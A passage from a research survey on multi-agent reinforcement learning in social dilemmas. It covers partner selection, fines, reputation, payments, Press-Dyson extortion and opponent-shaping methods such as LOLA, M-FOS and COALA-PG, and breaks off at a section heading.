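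Gemp and colleagues also used D3C in the Coin Game and Cleanup, but there every agent used it. In the Coin Game, the agents came close to the best possible total, although in some runs they temporarily went back to defecting. In Cleanup, they earned more than selfish learners and took turns cleaning. When the researchers instead trained all five agents to maximise the group's total, two always cleaned and the other three ate the apples.

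## Punishment, payments and partner choice as protection for conservative agents

Selfish agents learn to exploit partners that show restraint unconditionally. Tit-for-tat penalizes defection, but only if the same partners keep meeting and each can see what the other did. Researchers have also tried to discourage defection by letting agents choose their partners, fine one another, see who has contributed, or pay for cooperation. These mechanisms change a learner's behavior only if it loses more by defecting than it gains. Each mechanism also uses resources that someone has to provide, and defectors can sometimes use it too.

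### Choosing a partner by its last move

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained 20 selfish Q-learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the running payoffs. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and chose one agent as a partner, which could not refuse. The two then played a single game, in which each could respond to the other's last move. Each agent therefore played at least once per round, plus once for every agent that chose it. Choosing a partner earned no reward in itself.

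The population went through four phases:

1. Until about episode 2,500, the agents had not learned to choose well, and nearly all of them defected.
2. They then learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to defect against them.
3. From about episode 5,000, agents that others picked learned to retaliate, and exploitation fell steeply. By episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
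4. After episode 15,000, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played tit-for-tat.

When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered.

Cooperators did not benefit at first from being chosen often. When ten defectors pick a cooperator, it plays ten extra games and earns 0 from them if it cooperates, or 10 if it defects. Being chosen often therefore gave cooperative agents a lot of experience against defectors and an incentive to retaliate. Once they did, a defector that picked one of them earned 1 instead of 4.

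After a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector, its last move is a defection, so other agents are less likely to pick it in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoid this disadvantage, and in the third phase they earned the most while the tit-for-tat agents kept the defectors in check. Cooperation also depended on how much the agents explored. With more random moves, the population passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end, and with too few it had not reached cooperation after twice as many episodes.

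Better information about partners can help defectors more than cooperators. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents in a similar game for 200,000 rounds. Agents saw each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, and in half of the settings they also saw a label identifying the candidate. Without labels, the final level of cooperation was about the same for all three lengths of history, but cooperation peaked after about 100,000 rounds with the longer histories and about 50,000 with one move. A defector cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator by a single cooperative move, but it usually can by ten moves, because a retaliator's record contains some defections. Defectors that saw ten moves could therefore pick out the unconditional cooperators and avoid the rest.

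With labels and a history of one move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent. Son and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how much agents have to learn. A defector that nobody chooses only has to learn how to treat the one partner it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. With a history of 5 or 10 moves, agents relied less on the labels and cooperation rose above 50 per cent again.

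The same study assigned partners at random from each agent's neighbours in a network. Most runs on dense networks, where agents have many neighbours, ended in complete mutual defection. Merrill and McAvoy's populations, by contrast, recovered by changing partners. However, Son and colleagues combined Q-learning with single games, and Merrill and McAvoy blamed both features for earlier failures.

Partner choice protects an agent only if its reward gives it a reason to avoid defectors. The rule-following agents described earlier could also choose their partners, but they sought out defectors.

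### Leaving a partner and meeting a stranger

In both of those experiments, a defector's next partner could see its last move. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that information, so an agent knew nothing about a new partner. They trained 20 Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, either member of a pair could leave, and the game then matched both at random with other free agents. Each agent used one policy for its first game with a partner and another for all later games with that partner, and it learned when to leave as well as how to play.

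Within 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect against strangers. Since any new partner was likely to defect too, many also learned to stay with their partner after the first game, whatever had happened. By episode 100,000, the most common rule in later games was to stay with cooperators and leave defectors. Most agents started to cooperate in those games only after that. Cooperation reached 75 per cent at about 5 million episodes and stayed there, with about a quarter of agents changing partner in each round. Under random matching, the agents again learned to defect.

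Defecting against strangers protects the population from agents that defect, leave and repeat with a new partner. If everyone cooperated at first meetings, such an agent would earn 5 per round, or 100 in an episode, while a loyal cooperator would earn 60. When strangers defect, the same strategy earns 1 per round, or 20 in total. Two agents that defect against each other once and then cooperate earn 58 each.

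A more patient exploiter could defect for two rounds and then leave. Against partners that always cooperate from the second round, it would average (1 + 5)/2 = 3 per round, slightly more than the loyal pair's 2.9. Against tit-for-tat it would average only 1, because tit-for-tat would respond to the first defection by defecting in the second round. But two tit-for-tat agents that start by defecting would keep defecting, so some agents have to forgive. The trained populations contained both tit-for-tat and forgiving agents.

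Some agents learned part of the hit-and-run strategy, leaving after the first game if the partner had cooperated. Giving agents a separate policy for the second game as well reduced cooperation. Most agents then defected in the first two games, and cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes.

The threat of leaving also depends on how much partners differ. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed agents that each have a single probability of cooperating. Pairs stay together only if both members cooperated. In episodes of two rounds, the population moves towards cooperation when

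b × variance > 2c

where c is what cooperating costs a player, b is what it gains from a partner's cooperation, and the variance is that of the cooperation probabilities in the population. If all agents are alike, a replacement is no better or worse than the old partner, so losing a partner is no punishment. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4. With the running payoffs (b = 3 and c = 1), the left side is therefore at most 0.75, and two rounds are never enough. Longer episodes relax the condition. Even then, cooperation rises without becoming universal. If pairs always stay together, or always separate, these agents end up defecting completely.

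### Punishing is a contribution too

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents share one map and cannot get away from a defector, but they can fine it. In the five-player game where contributing costs 1 point and returns 0.6 to every player, a player who stops contributing gains only 0.4, so a fine of 3 points is a deterrent. If another player pays 1 point to impose that fine and the defector then contributes again, every player receives 0.6 more per round. The punisher recovers its cost after two rounds, but the other three cooperators receive the same benefit without paying for the fine.

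Punishment is itself a public good, so each cooperator does best if another one punishes, and if all of them wait, nobody does. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. In the model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), only the payoff that punishers give up to punish determines how far they fall behind cooperators that do not punish. Each fine also reduces the group's total points, because the punisher and the target both lose points and nobody receives them.

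An outside authority, if there is one, can take on the loss that comes with punishing. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 trials in which agents deliberated over rules for their own group. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation to apply. They never proposed that agents should accept a loss to punish one another.

The effect of fines also depends on what the punisher is trying to achieve. The envious agents in Harvest used a beam to fine over-harvesters, which helped the group, while agents in the 2017 commons game used a similar beam to seize territory.

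### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, present a method that decides whom to fine, how much and how often. It works in three steps:

1. **Detection.** Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's possible actions would reduce the agent's own reward the most. The network assigns each action a probability, with higher values for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
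2. **Scaling.** The worst action gets the full fine, and a milder defection gets a fraction of it, equal to its probability divided by that of the worst action. The punisher's cost shrinks by the same fraction.
3. **Giving up.** The agent starts by punishing every defection. It then lowers the probability of punishing according to the share of earlier periods in which the co-player's defections did not decrease.

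In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, the fraction was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two partial levels, and 0 for contributing in full.

The five-player example shows how large the fine has to be. If the four others each fine a defector δ points, contributing changes a player's payoff by

0.6 − 1 + 4δ

which is positive when δ exceeds 0.1. The cost of punishing others does not appear, because a player pays it whether or not it contributes. In the experiments, all agents contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, for every cost tested up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, so a high cost can still get in the way of learning.

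Tang and colleagues also tested four spatial games. In the Coin Game, where each fine took 1.1 points from both the punisher and the punished agent, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone and together earned 24.6 points. With an untrained detection network, they earned 0.01. Letting agents give up punishing when fines failed made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, since they soon had little to punish. It helped against a co-player programmed always to defect, because agents that could not give up kept losing points on useless fines.

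In the Coin Game, giving ordinary selfish learners a punishing action did not stop them from taking each other's coins. Another method gave agents a bonus for punishing, but both players then punished everything and never learned to collect coins.

Adaptive punishment avoids the second-order problem because agents don't choose whether to punish. The learned policy selects moves in the game, while a fixed formula issues the fines, so no agent can learn to stop punishing to keep more of its reward. When one such agent played with ordinary selfish learners, the learners shifted towards cooperation. By the earlier calculation, though, co-players that do not punish would still earn more than the agent that does.

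The formula has two other weaknesses. A defector that ignores fines for long enough will eventually face few of them. The formula also uses the punisher's own reward to detect defection, which is unreliable in a game like Harvest, where even a careful harvester takes apples that the punisher could have eaten. A selfish agent could therefore fine its rivals for any harvesting. The four spatial games did not include Harvest.

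### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

Agents also have to learn how to punish, and practice on unimportant offences can help. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), groups of eight agents gathered berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. The delay made it very hard for agents to discover the cause.

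The experiment had three conditions. With no rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a rule against eating the poisonous berry, an agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, which could then punish it with a beam. The third condition added a rule against eating a harmless berry.

Under either set of rules, the agents first became good at hitting marked rule-breakers and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Groups with both the useful and the pointless rule ate more forbidden berries at first than groups with only the useful rule, but later ate fewer and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues attribute the later improvement to the extra early offences, which gave the agents more chances to learn how punishment works. Groups with only the useful rule sometimes relapsed into hitting innocent agents, while groups with both rules did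 not.

The pointless rule also had a drawback, because each justified hit reduced the group's total reward by 20 points. That total was higher with the rule only in the middle stages of training, and the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify.

This experiment does not solve the free-rider problem, because the game rewarded agents for punishing. An agent lost 20 points for firing but gained 35 for hitting a marked agent, a net gain of 15. Selfish agents therefore had an incentive to punish, and would have enforced any rule the designers chose. In 2026, Tang and colleagues used a related foraging game in which some agents could gain by eating forbidden berries, which permanently reduced the value of everyone else's berries. Their agents learned to avoid the forbidden berries without any reward for punishing, although the fines were built into the game.

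### Reputation in Cleanup

A record of who contributes can change behaviour even without a fine. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players had different colours and could see bars showing how much each player had recently cleaned. In seven other episodes, each player's co-players all looked the same, and players saw only their own bar. Half of the groups played the anonymous episodes first. Players earned money for their apples.

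People cleaned significantly more when others could identify them, and their groups earned more. They took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. In both conditions, players could pay 4 points to fine another player 40, so being identifiable may have changed how people used fines as well as how much they cared about their reputation.

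The researchers then trained 120 agents with an intrinsic reward for reputation,

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, falling behind the average cost about 15 times as much as being ahead of it by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the agents received a very noisy version of the information about who had cleaned. The agents reproduced the human pattern: when they could identify one another, they cleaned more, earned more and took turns more.

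This does not show that selfish learners will discover the value of a good reputation. The designers added a reward for keeping up with the average and chose cleaning as the behavior to measure. Nothing in the game punished a bad reputation, so an agent without the added reward could have ignored its reputation and relied on the others to clean. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also note that a different motive might explain the human results equally well.

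### Paying for cooperation

Paying a co-player to cooperate avoids the waste of a fine, since the co-player gains what the payer loses. With the running payoffs, any payment between 1 (what the co-player gives up by cooperating) and 3 (what the payer gains from that cooperation) leaves both better off than if the co-player had defected.

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues let selfish agents give away part of their reward. More of them then reached the better equilibrium in coordination games where cooperating is risky, such as Stag Hunt. In such games, the payments can stop once both players cooperate, because neither gains by defecting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payments have to continue because each player would still gain by defecting.

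*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced agents that learn how much reward to give other agents. Each agent estimates how these incentives will change the recipient's policy and adjusts them to increase its own later reward. It therefore has a reason to stop giving them if the recipient will cooperate without them.

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) found that payments between agents can leave either side worse off. An agent counts as exploited if it earns less, payments included, than it would have earned as an independent learner. In one test, two agents had to escape from a room. One could give up 1 point to pull a lever, which let the other leave through a door and collect 1.1 points. Independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With payments, one agent learned to pull the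 lever, but the other then stopped paying and kept the whole reward. The first agent went on pulling the lever at a loss.

Chelărescu then let agents refuse payments. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. The test was demanding because only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would have left both agents better off.

In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples and paid it. The cleaner ended with 100 points and the payer with −60, whereas independent learners earned about 5 each. When the payer tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped working. Kong and colleagues point out that in this method the payments do not come out of what the payer has already earned, which may explain the size of its loss. Their own agents can give away only a share of their reward. They also describe a method that uses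 contracts to limit payments to agents that have behaved as agreed.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | What an agent must observe | Who bears the cost | How a selfish learner can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing partners | The candidates' past moves | Retaliators, which others then avoid | It finds unconditional cooperators and exploits them |
| Leaving partners | The current partner's moves | Everyone, through defection at first meetings | It exploits a partner and moves on |
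| Fines | Who did what, and how harmful it was | The punisher, as well as the target | It lets others punish, or fines its rivals |
| Reputation | How much each member has contributed | The members that contribute | It ignores its reputation and free-rides |
| Payments | Whether the co-player did what the payment was for | The payer | It stops paying once the co-player has learned to cooperate, or demands more to continue |

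Of these tools, only partner choice led purely selfish learners to protect cooperation without a built-in motive, a bounty or a fixed rule for punishing. But it works only in games between pairs, so conservative agents in a shared orchard must rely on fines, reputation or payments.

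## Mixing agents that learn in different ways

Agents in a mixed population can differ in how they learn as well as in their goals. Most of the agents described so far were independent, or naive, learners. A learning-aware agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what its co-players learn. It can use this to lead a naive learner towards cooperation, and can also keep most of the gains for itself.

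### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix a relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extorter chooses the relation

own payoff − P = χ × (co-player's payoff − P)

where the payoffs are averages per round and χ is a number above 1. Each player's surplus is what it earns beyond mutual defection, and the extorter's surplus is always χ times the co-player's.

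With the running payoffs, an extorter can achieve χ = 3 by cooperating with probability 0.6 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. Suppose that the co-player cooperates in a share y of the rounds of a long game, so the extorter cooperates in a share 0.6y. In this game a player gets 1 point per round, plus 3 whenever its co-player cooperates and minus 1 whenever it cooperates itself. The averages are therefore

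extorter: 1 + 3y − 0.6y = 1 + 2.4y
co-player: 1 + 3(0.6y) − y = 1 + 0.8y

| The co-player cooperates | Extorter earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The co-player's best reply is to always cooperate. It then earns 1.8, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection but well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. The extorter earns 3.4, so this is exploitation in the strict sense.

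If the extorter returns cooperation with probability k instead of 0.6, the multiple is

χ = (3 − k)/(3k − 1)

At k = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and χ = 1. As k falls towards 1/3, χ grows without limit. At k = 1/3 the co-player no longer gains by cooperating, the same threshold found earlier for any co-player that responds to the last move.

Extortion only works against a co-player that adapts. An extorter earns only 1 point per round against a permanent defector or another extorter. When two extorters meet, each one's surplus above 1 point has to be three times the other's, so both surpluses must be zero.

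This weakness matters in populations where players copy whoever does best. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated players on a grid with five strategies. When players imitated successful neighbours, extorters and unconditional cooperators both died out. When players tried a random strategy and tended to keep it if it scored higher against their current neighbours, all five strategies could coexist. Extorters spread by chance among defectors, because the two did equally well there, and players next to an extorter then did better by cooperating. Experiments with learning agents have since found a similar sequence from defection through extortion to cooperation.

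### How an agent learns to shape its co-players

LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, has the agent look one step ahead in its co-player's learning. Let θ be the agent's parameters and φ the co-player's, and let V and W be their expected rewards. A naive learner follows the gradient of V(θ, φ). A LOLA agent follows the gradient of

V(θ, φ + η ∇W(θ, φ))

where the second argument is the co-player's policy after one naive learning step of size η. The agent differentiates through that step, so its gradient includes the effect of its own behaviour on what the co-player learns.

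This changes nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the co-player's gradient is −1 whatever the agent does. In the repeated game, the co-player's gain from one more cooperation is 3γk − 1, where k is now the agent's responsiveness. The agent can make its co-player's gradient positive by returning cooperation more reliably. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat, while naive learners in the same game defected.

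*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that LOLA needs the co-player's parameters or a model fitted to its actions. LOLA also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

M-FOS, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one larger game. At each step of this game, the agent chooses a policy for the next episode, and the co-player then updates. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many episodes, without differentiating through either player's learning.

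Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which never averages less than −2 in this version of the game. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense cannot push a co-player that low, but a learner that only follows its current gradient can be led into such a score. When the researchers replaced the naive learner with one that worked out a best response to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS settled on something close to true extortion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this as a spontaneous rediscovery of a strategy that theorists had only recently identified.

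According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents usually exploit naive learners when trained against them, but learn to reciprocate when trained against each other.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces COALA-PG. A single recurrent network takes as input the agent's own history of play across many episodes, which contains evidence of how the co-player is learning. The naive co-player updates after every episode, while the agent updates only after a series of episodes.

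Batches complicate this kind of training because a naive learner usually averages over B games played in parallel before it updates, so each of the agent's actions has only about 1/B of the influence on that update. The same action has its full effect on the current game's reward, which outweighs the benefit of shaping. COALA-PG corrects the imbalance by dividing the current game's return by B and crediting each action with the average later return across all B games. Meulemans and colleagues found that the M-FOS update omits this division, so it gives the current game 16 times too much weight in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, which use 16 parallel games.

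Later methods need less information. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* introduced DUOS, which uses a network to learn the update rule, then keeps the network fixed while the rule trains new policies.

| Method | What the agent uses | What it assumes about co-players |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The co-player's parameters and payoffs, or a fitted model of its policy | They take naive gradient steps of a known size |
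| M-FOS | Both policies in matrix games; the game state and both players' rewards in the Coin Game | They update between episodes by a rule that stays the same |
| COALA-PG | Its own history of play over many episodes | Naive ones learn in batches, faster than the agent itself |
| DUOS | Its own experience and payoff matrix | They resemble those it met while learning the rule |

### Naive and learning-aware agents in one pool

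Meulemans and colleagues used these methods to study why learning-awareness leads to cooperation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The agents' strategies depended on the previous round, and the researchers calculated the gradients exactly.

Learning-aware agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out as permanent defectors. Over 64 runs, Press and Dyson's formula closely fitted the learned strategies but not random ones.

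When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative. In the running example, two players that return cooperation with probability 0.6 and never forgive a defection end up earning 1 each. If one of them starts to cooperate after 10 per cent of the other's defections, it cooperates in about 14 per cent of rounds and its average payoff rises to 1.11, although the other player gains more and earns 1.34. Either player would benefit from making this change, so the gradient of each player's own payoff points towards cooperation.

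This only works while both players return cooperation often enough. In the populations that Merrill and McAvoy trained in 2025, pairs of extortionate agents pushed each other towards defection. These agents may have returned cooperation too rarely, because when players discount the future by a factor γ, an agent has to return cooperation more than 1/(3γ) of the time to make cooperating worthwhile for the other player.

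Meulemans and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another when their training pool included naive learners, but defected when it did not. By playing naive learners, an agent learns that its behaviour can change a co-player's, and it shifts from defection towards extortion. It then shifts from extortion towards cooperation as it meets other extorters. Without naive learners, no co-player changes during the series of episodes an agent observes, so a defector has no evidence that returning cooperation would have any effect.

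Neither mutual defection nor mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in the mixed pool. An agent can do better than defecting by rewarding a naive learner that has just cooperated. It can do better than tit-for-tat by switching to a slightly different strategy that shapes naive learners faster, and agents that made this switch still cooperated fully with each other.

The results held when the agents were neural networks that had to learn from sampled games. Each game lasted 10 rounds, and a series had 20 episodes. Three quarters of an agent's co-players were naive learners, but agents were not told which kind they were facing. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners, rarely defecting in the early episodes and exploiting the learners towards the end.

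Groups trained with the M-FOS update all learned to defect. This partly fails to replicate the 2022 result, in which M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate using simple tables of probabilities and exact payoffs. But M-FOS agents cooperated when their learning-aware co-players used COALA-PG. Both kinds of agent then scored about 0.85, close to the 1 that full cooperation yields.

### Why pairs of LOLA agents cooperate

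LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners in the population, which seems to contradict the result for pools. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the way a LOLA agent simulates its co-player, as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. After one or two simulated updates, this learner still closely resembles the real co-player, so the agent in effect trains against a naive learner and another extorter at once. After many updates, it no longer resembles the co-player, and only the incentive to extort remains.

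They tested this by letting pairs of LOLA agents look up to 20 steps ahead. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked far ahead earned little. To find out whether the far-sighted agents were simply defecting, they froze one agent's policy and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation. The two LOLA agents had therefore been trying to extort each other, with the same result as the two extorters in the worked example. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real co-player back into the update improved their payoffs.

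An agent can thus do worse by planning further ahead, if its model of the co-player becomes less accurate as it does so.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) measured how much looking ahead helps, using a related method that can account for an agent's own future learning, its co-player's, or both. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary policy gradients reached cooperation in 8 per cent of runs, and accounting only for the agent's own learning did no better. Accounting for the co-player's learning made the difference, raising the success rate to between 32 and 37 per cent, though about two thirds of runs still failed. In Stag Hunt, the share of starting points that led to cooperation rose from 27 to 43 per cent. Early results with neural networks were noisier.

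### CleanUp-lite

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a small version of Cleanup. Two players move around a grid of 20 squares, with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. A new patch of waste appears in the river with probability 0.35 per step, and a player removes it by walking onto it. On each step, an apple appears with probability 1 if there is no waste, 2/3 with one patch, 1/3 with two, and 0 with three or more. Each episode lasts 64 steps and begins with three patches, so a player must clean before any apples can appear. Players can also fire a beam that freezes the other player for five steps.

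Against naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG earned more than agents trained with the other learning-aware methods. The COALA-PG agents got the naive learners to fire less often and do more of the cleaning. The naive learners also earned more than they did with the other methods' agents, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples to share.

In a mixed pool, pairs of COALA-PG agents earned more than pairs trained by the other methods, split the cleaning more evenly and fired less. Each series had only five episodes, too few for a naive learner to make progress from scratch, so the researchers started the naive learners as copies of the learning-aware agents. Both kinds therefore began with the same skills and differed only in how they learned.

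In CleanUp-lite, the agents trained either with only naive learners or in a mixed pool, so the evidence that learning-aware agents fail without naive ones comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Learning to adapt within a game

COALA-PG requires two groups of agents, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents are recurrent networks that see every move so far in the current game. Such a network can learn to adapt to its co-player during a game without changing its parameters, a process called in-context learning. The same agent then learns quickly within a game and slowly from one game to the next.

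The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs Meulemans and colleagues used. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves alone what kind of co-player they had.

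Weis and colleagues trained the agents with either A2C, a standard policy gradient method, or a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the whole course of a game and uses its predictions to look 15 rounds ahead. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten runs.

Defecting was the best reply to most of the fixed strategies, so training against them did not directly teach the agents to cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only against a co-player that is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. If the strategies responded only to the agent's last move, with both probabilities drawn at random, one in eight would meet that condition. This is a rough guide, because the actual strategies also took account of their own last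 move. From such varied partners, the agents learned to find out how a co-player responds and adjust to it.

The researchers traced how this leads to cooperation by training agents in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its co-player and move to the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by taking advantage of its readiness to adapt.
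3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and the parameter updates then reinforced the change.

At the second stage, the extorter that used Predictive Policy Improvement earned about 0.9 per round, which was more than its victim earned but less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, apparently by using a more irregular strategy that exploited its particular victim's weaknesses. The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. Depending on the random seed, some pairs of extorters began to cooperate but later collapsed into mutual defection.

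In two further tests, learning agents defected when the fixed strategies were removed, and also when the fixed strategies remained but the agents were told at the start of each game who they were facing. An agent that already knows its co-player doesn't need to learn from the co-player's moves, so it doesn't adapt during the game and the co-player has no adaptation to shape.

This conflicts with the usual assumption that better information about partners helps cooperation. Labels also reduced cooperation in Son and colleagues' partner-choice experiments when agents saw only one past move, though for a different reason.

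### When only the speed of learning differs

The populations that Wolfe and Plotkin simulated in October 2026 contained no learning-aware agents. They cooperated when individual learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with an average of 0.2, and defected when every agent's rate was 0.2.

Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates midway and found that variation mattered before forgiveness collapsed, but not afterward. A population that started with varied rates still went on to cooperate when they gave it equal, low rates after the collapse. A population that started with equal rates still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates at the same stage. Variation can preserve strategies that reciprocate cooperation, but it cannot bring them back once they are gone.

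The stage after the collapse partly resembles extortion. An agent that cooperated gave up half of what its partner gained, so an agent that never forgives but returns cooperation more than half the time has the same form as the extorter in the worked example. The others get higher payoffs by cooperating more with such agents.

Variation also helped populations recover. The researchers pushed varied and equal-rate populations away from generous tit-for-tat in random directions, 500 times each. The varied populations always returned to reliably repaying cooperation, while the equal-rate ones never did. But populations of ten gave mixed results, and no amount of variation was enough when the benefit of cooperation was too small relative to its cost.

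Different learning rates can make cooperation between two agents less likely. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studied two agents that switch to cooperation only if both come to favour it in the same round, which was most likely when they learned at similar speeds. Wolfe and Plotkin's 2026 result does not contradict this, because it relies on the rest of a population learning from slow reciprocators, and a pair has no such group.

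### Is it diversity that produces cooperation?

All three teams conclude that diversity produces cooperation, but each studied a different kind of diversity. Meulemans and colleagues mixed two kinds of agents, those that observe others' learning and those that do not. Weis and colleagues mixed learners with strategies that never learn. Wolfe and Plotkin varied a single number among otherwise identical learners. None of the studies mixed selfish and prosocial rewards.

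Diversity isn't always necessary for cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two Q-learners can learn to cooperate even when they share one table of values, and Wolfe and Plotkin's populations of agents with equal learning rates cooperated once their updates contained some random noise. Diversity also doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent against partners with four different social preferences, it defected against all of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because none of the partners changed its behaviour in response.

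A narrower explanation fits the evidence better. Selfish learners move towards cooperation when they keep meeting co-players whose later behaviour depends on how they are treated, and when their training lets them detect this. These co-players are naive learners in the first study, agents that adapt during a game in the second, and slow learners that still reciprocate in the third. A mixture helps if it keeps responsive co-players in the population, but adding more kinds of unresponsive partner would not help.

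DUOS trained on a mixture of self-play (40 per cent), naive learners (40 per cent) and two nearly fixed strategies. In a tournament against established shaping methods, it ranked first both overall and when playing against itself. But its self-play training credited each agent with the average of both agents' payoffs, which gave them a direct reason to cooperate with other DUOS agents. The result therefore doesn't test whether purely selfish agents would cooperate with each other.

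### Do the naive learners pay for it?

A naive learner facing an extorter usually earns more than it would under mutual defection but less than under fair cooperation. In the worked example, it earns 1.8, compared with 1 and 3 respectively. It can do even worse against M-FOS, whose victim earned less than a permanent defector would have. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners did better with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by other learning-aware methods, but this comparison does not show how they would have done among themselves.

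A shaper whose payoffs favor mutual cooperation can leave its co-player much better off. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changed a language-model shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, while its naive co-player kept the ordinary payoffs. The shaper earned 5.88 per step and the naive learner 2.86, compared with 1 each when neither agent shaped the other. This doesn't show that a shaper with ordinary payoffs would benefit its co-player as much.

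The unequal shares give naive learners a reason to become learning-aware, so a mixed pool might not be stable if its members could choose how to learn. If they all switched, the pool would lose the agents that drew the others away from defection. This cannot happen in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, because the researchers fix the proportion of naive co-players at 75 per cent. At the end of each series, they also discard what each naive learner has learned, so none of them can learn to resist.

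An agent can also be aware of some agents' learning but not others'. Meulemans and colleagues expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA agents as it does naive ones, so they did not train it against them. A LOLA agent looks ahead, but it learns as fast as a naive learner and cannot observe the slower updates of a COALA-PG agent. In a pool of agents that learn at different speeds, those that learn most slowly and see the most of the others' learning would have the advantage.

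In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, slow learners are at a disadvantage, but only temporarily. While most of the population defects, an agent that still forgives defection loses payoff by cooperating with agents that don't cooperate back. Once the population reaches generous tit-for-tat, everyone earns nearly as much as under full cooperation.

### From matrix games to larger ones

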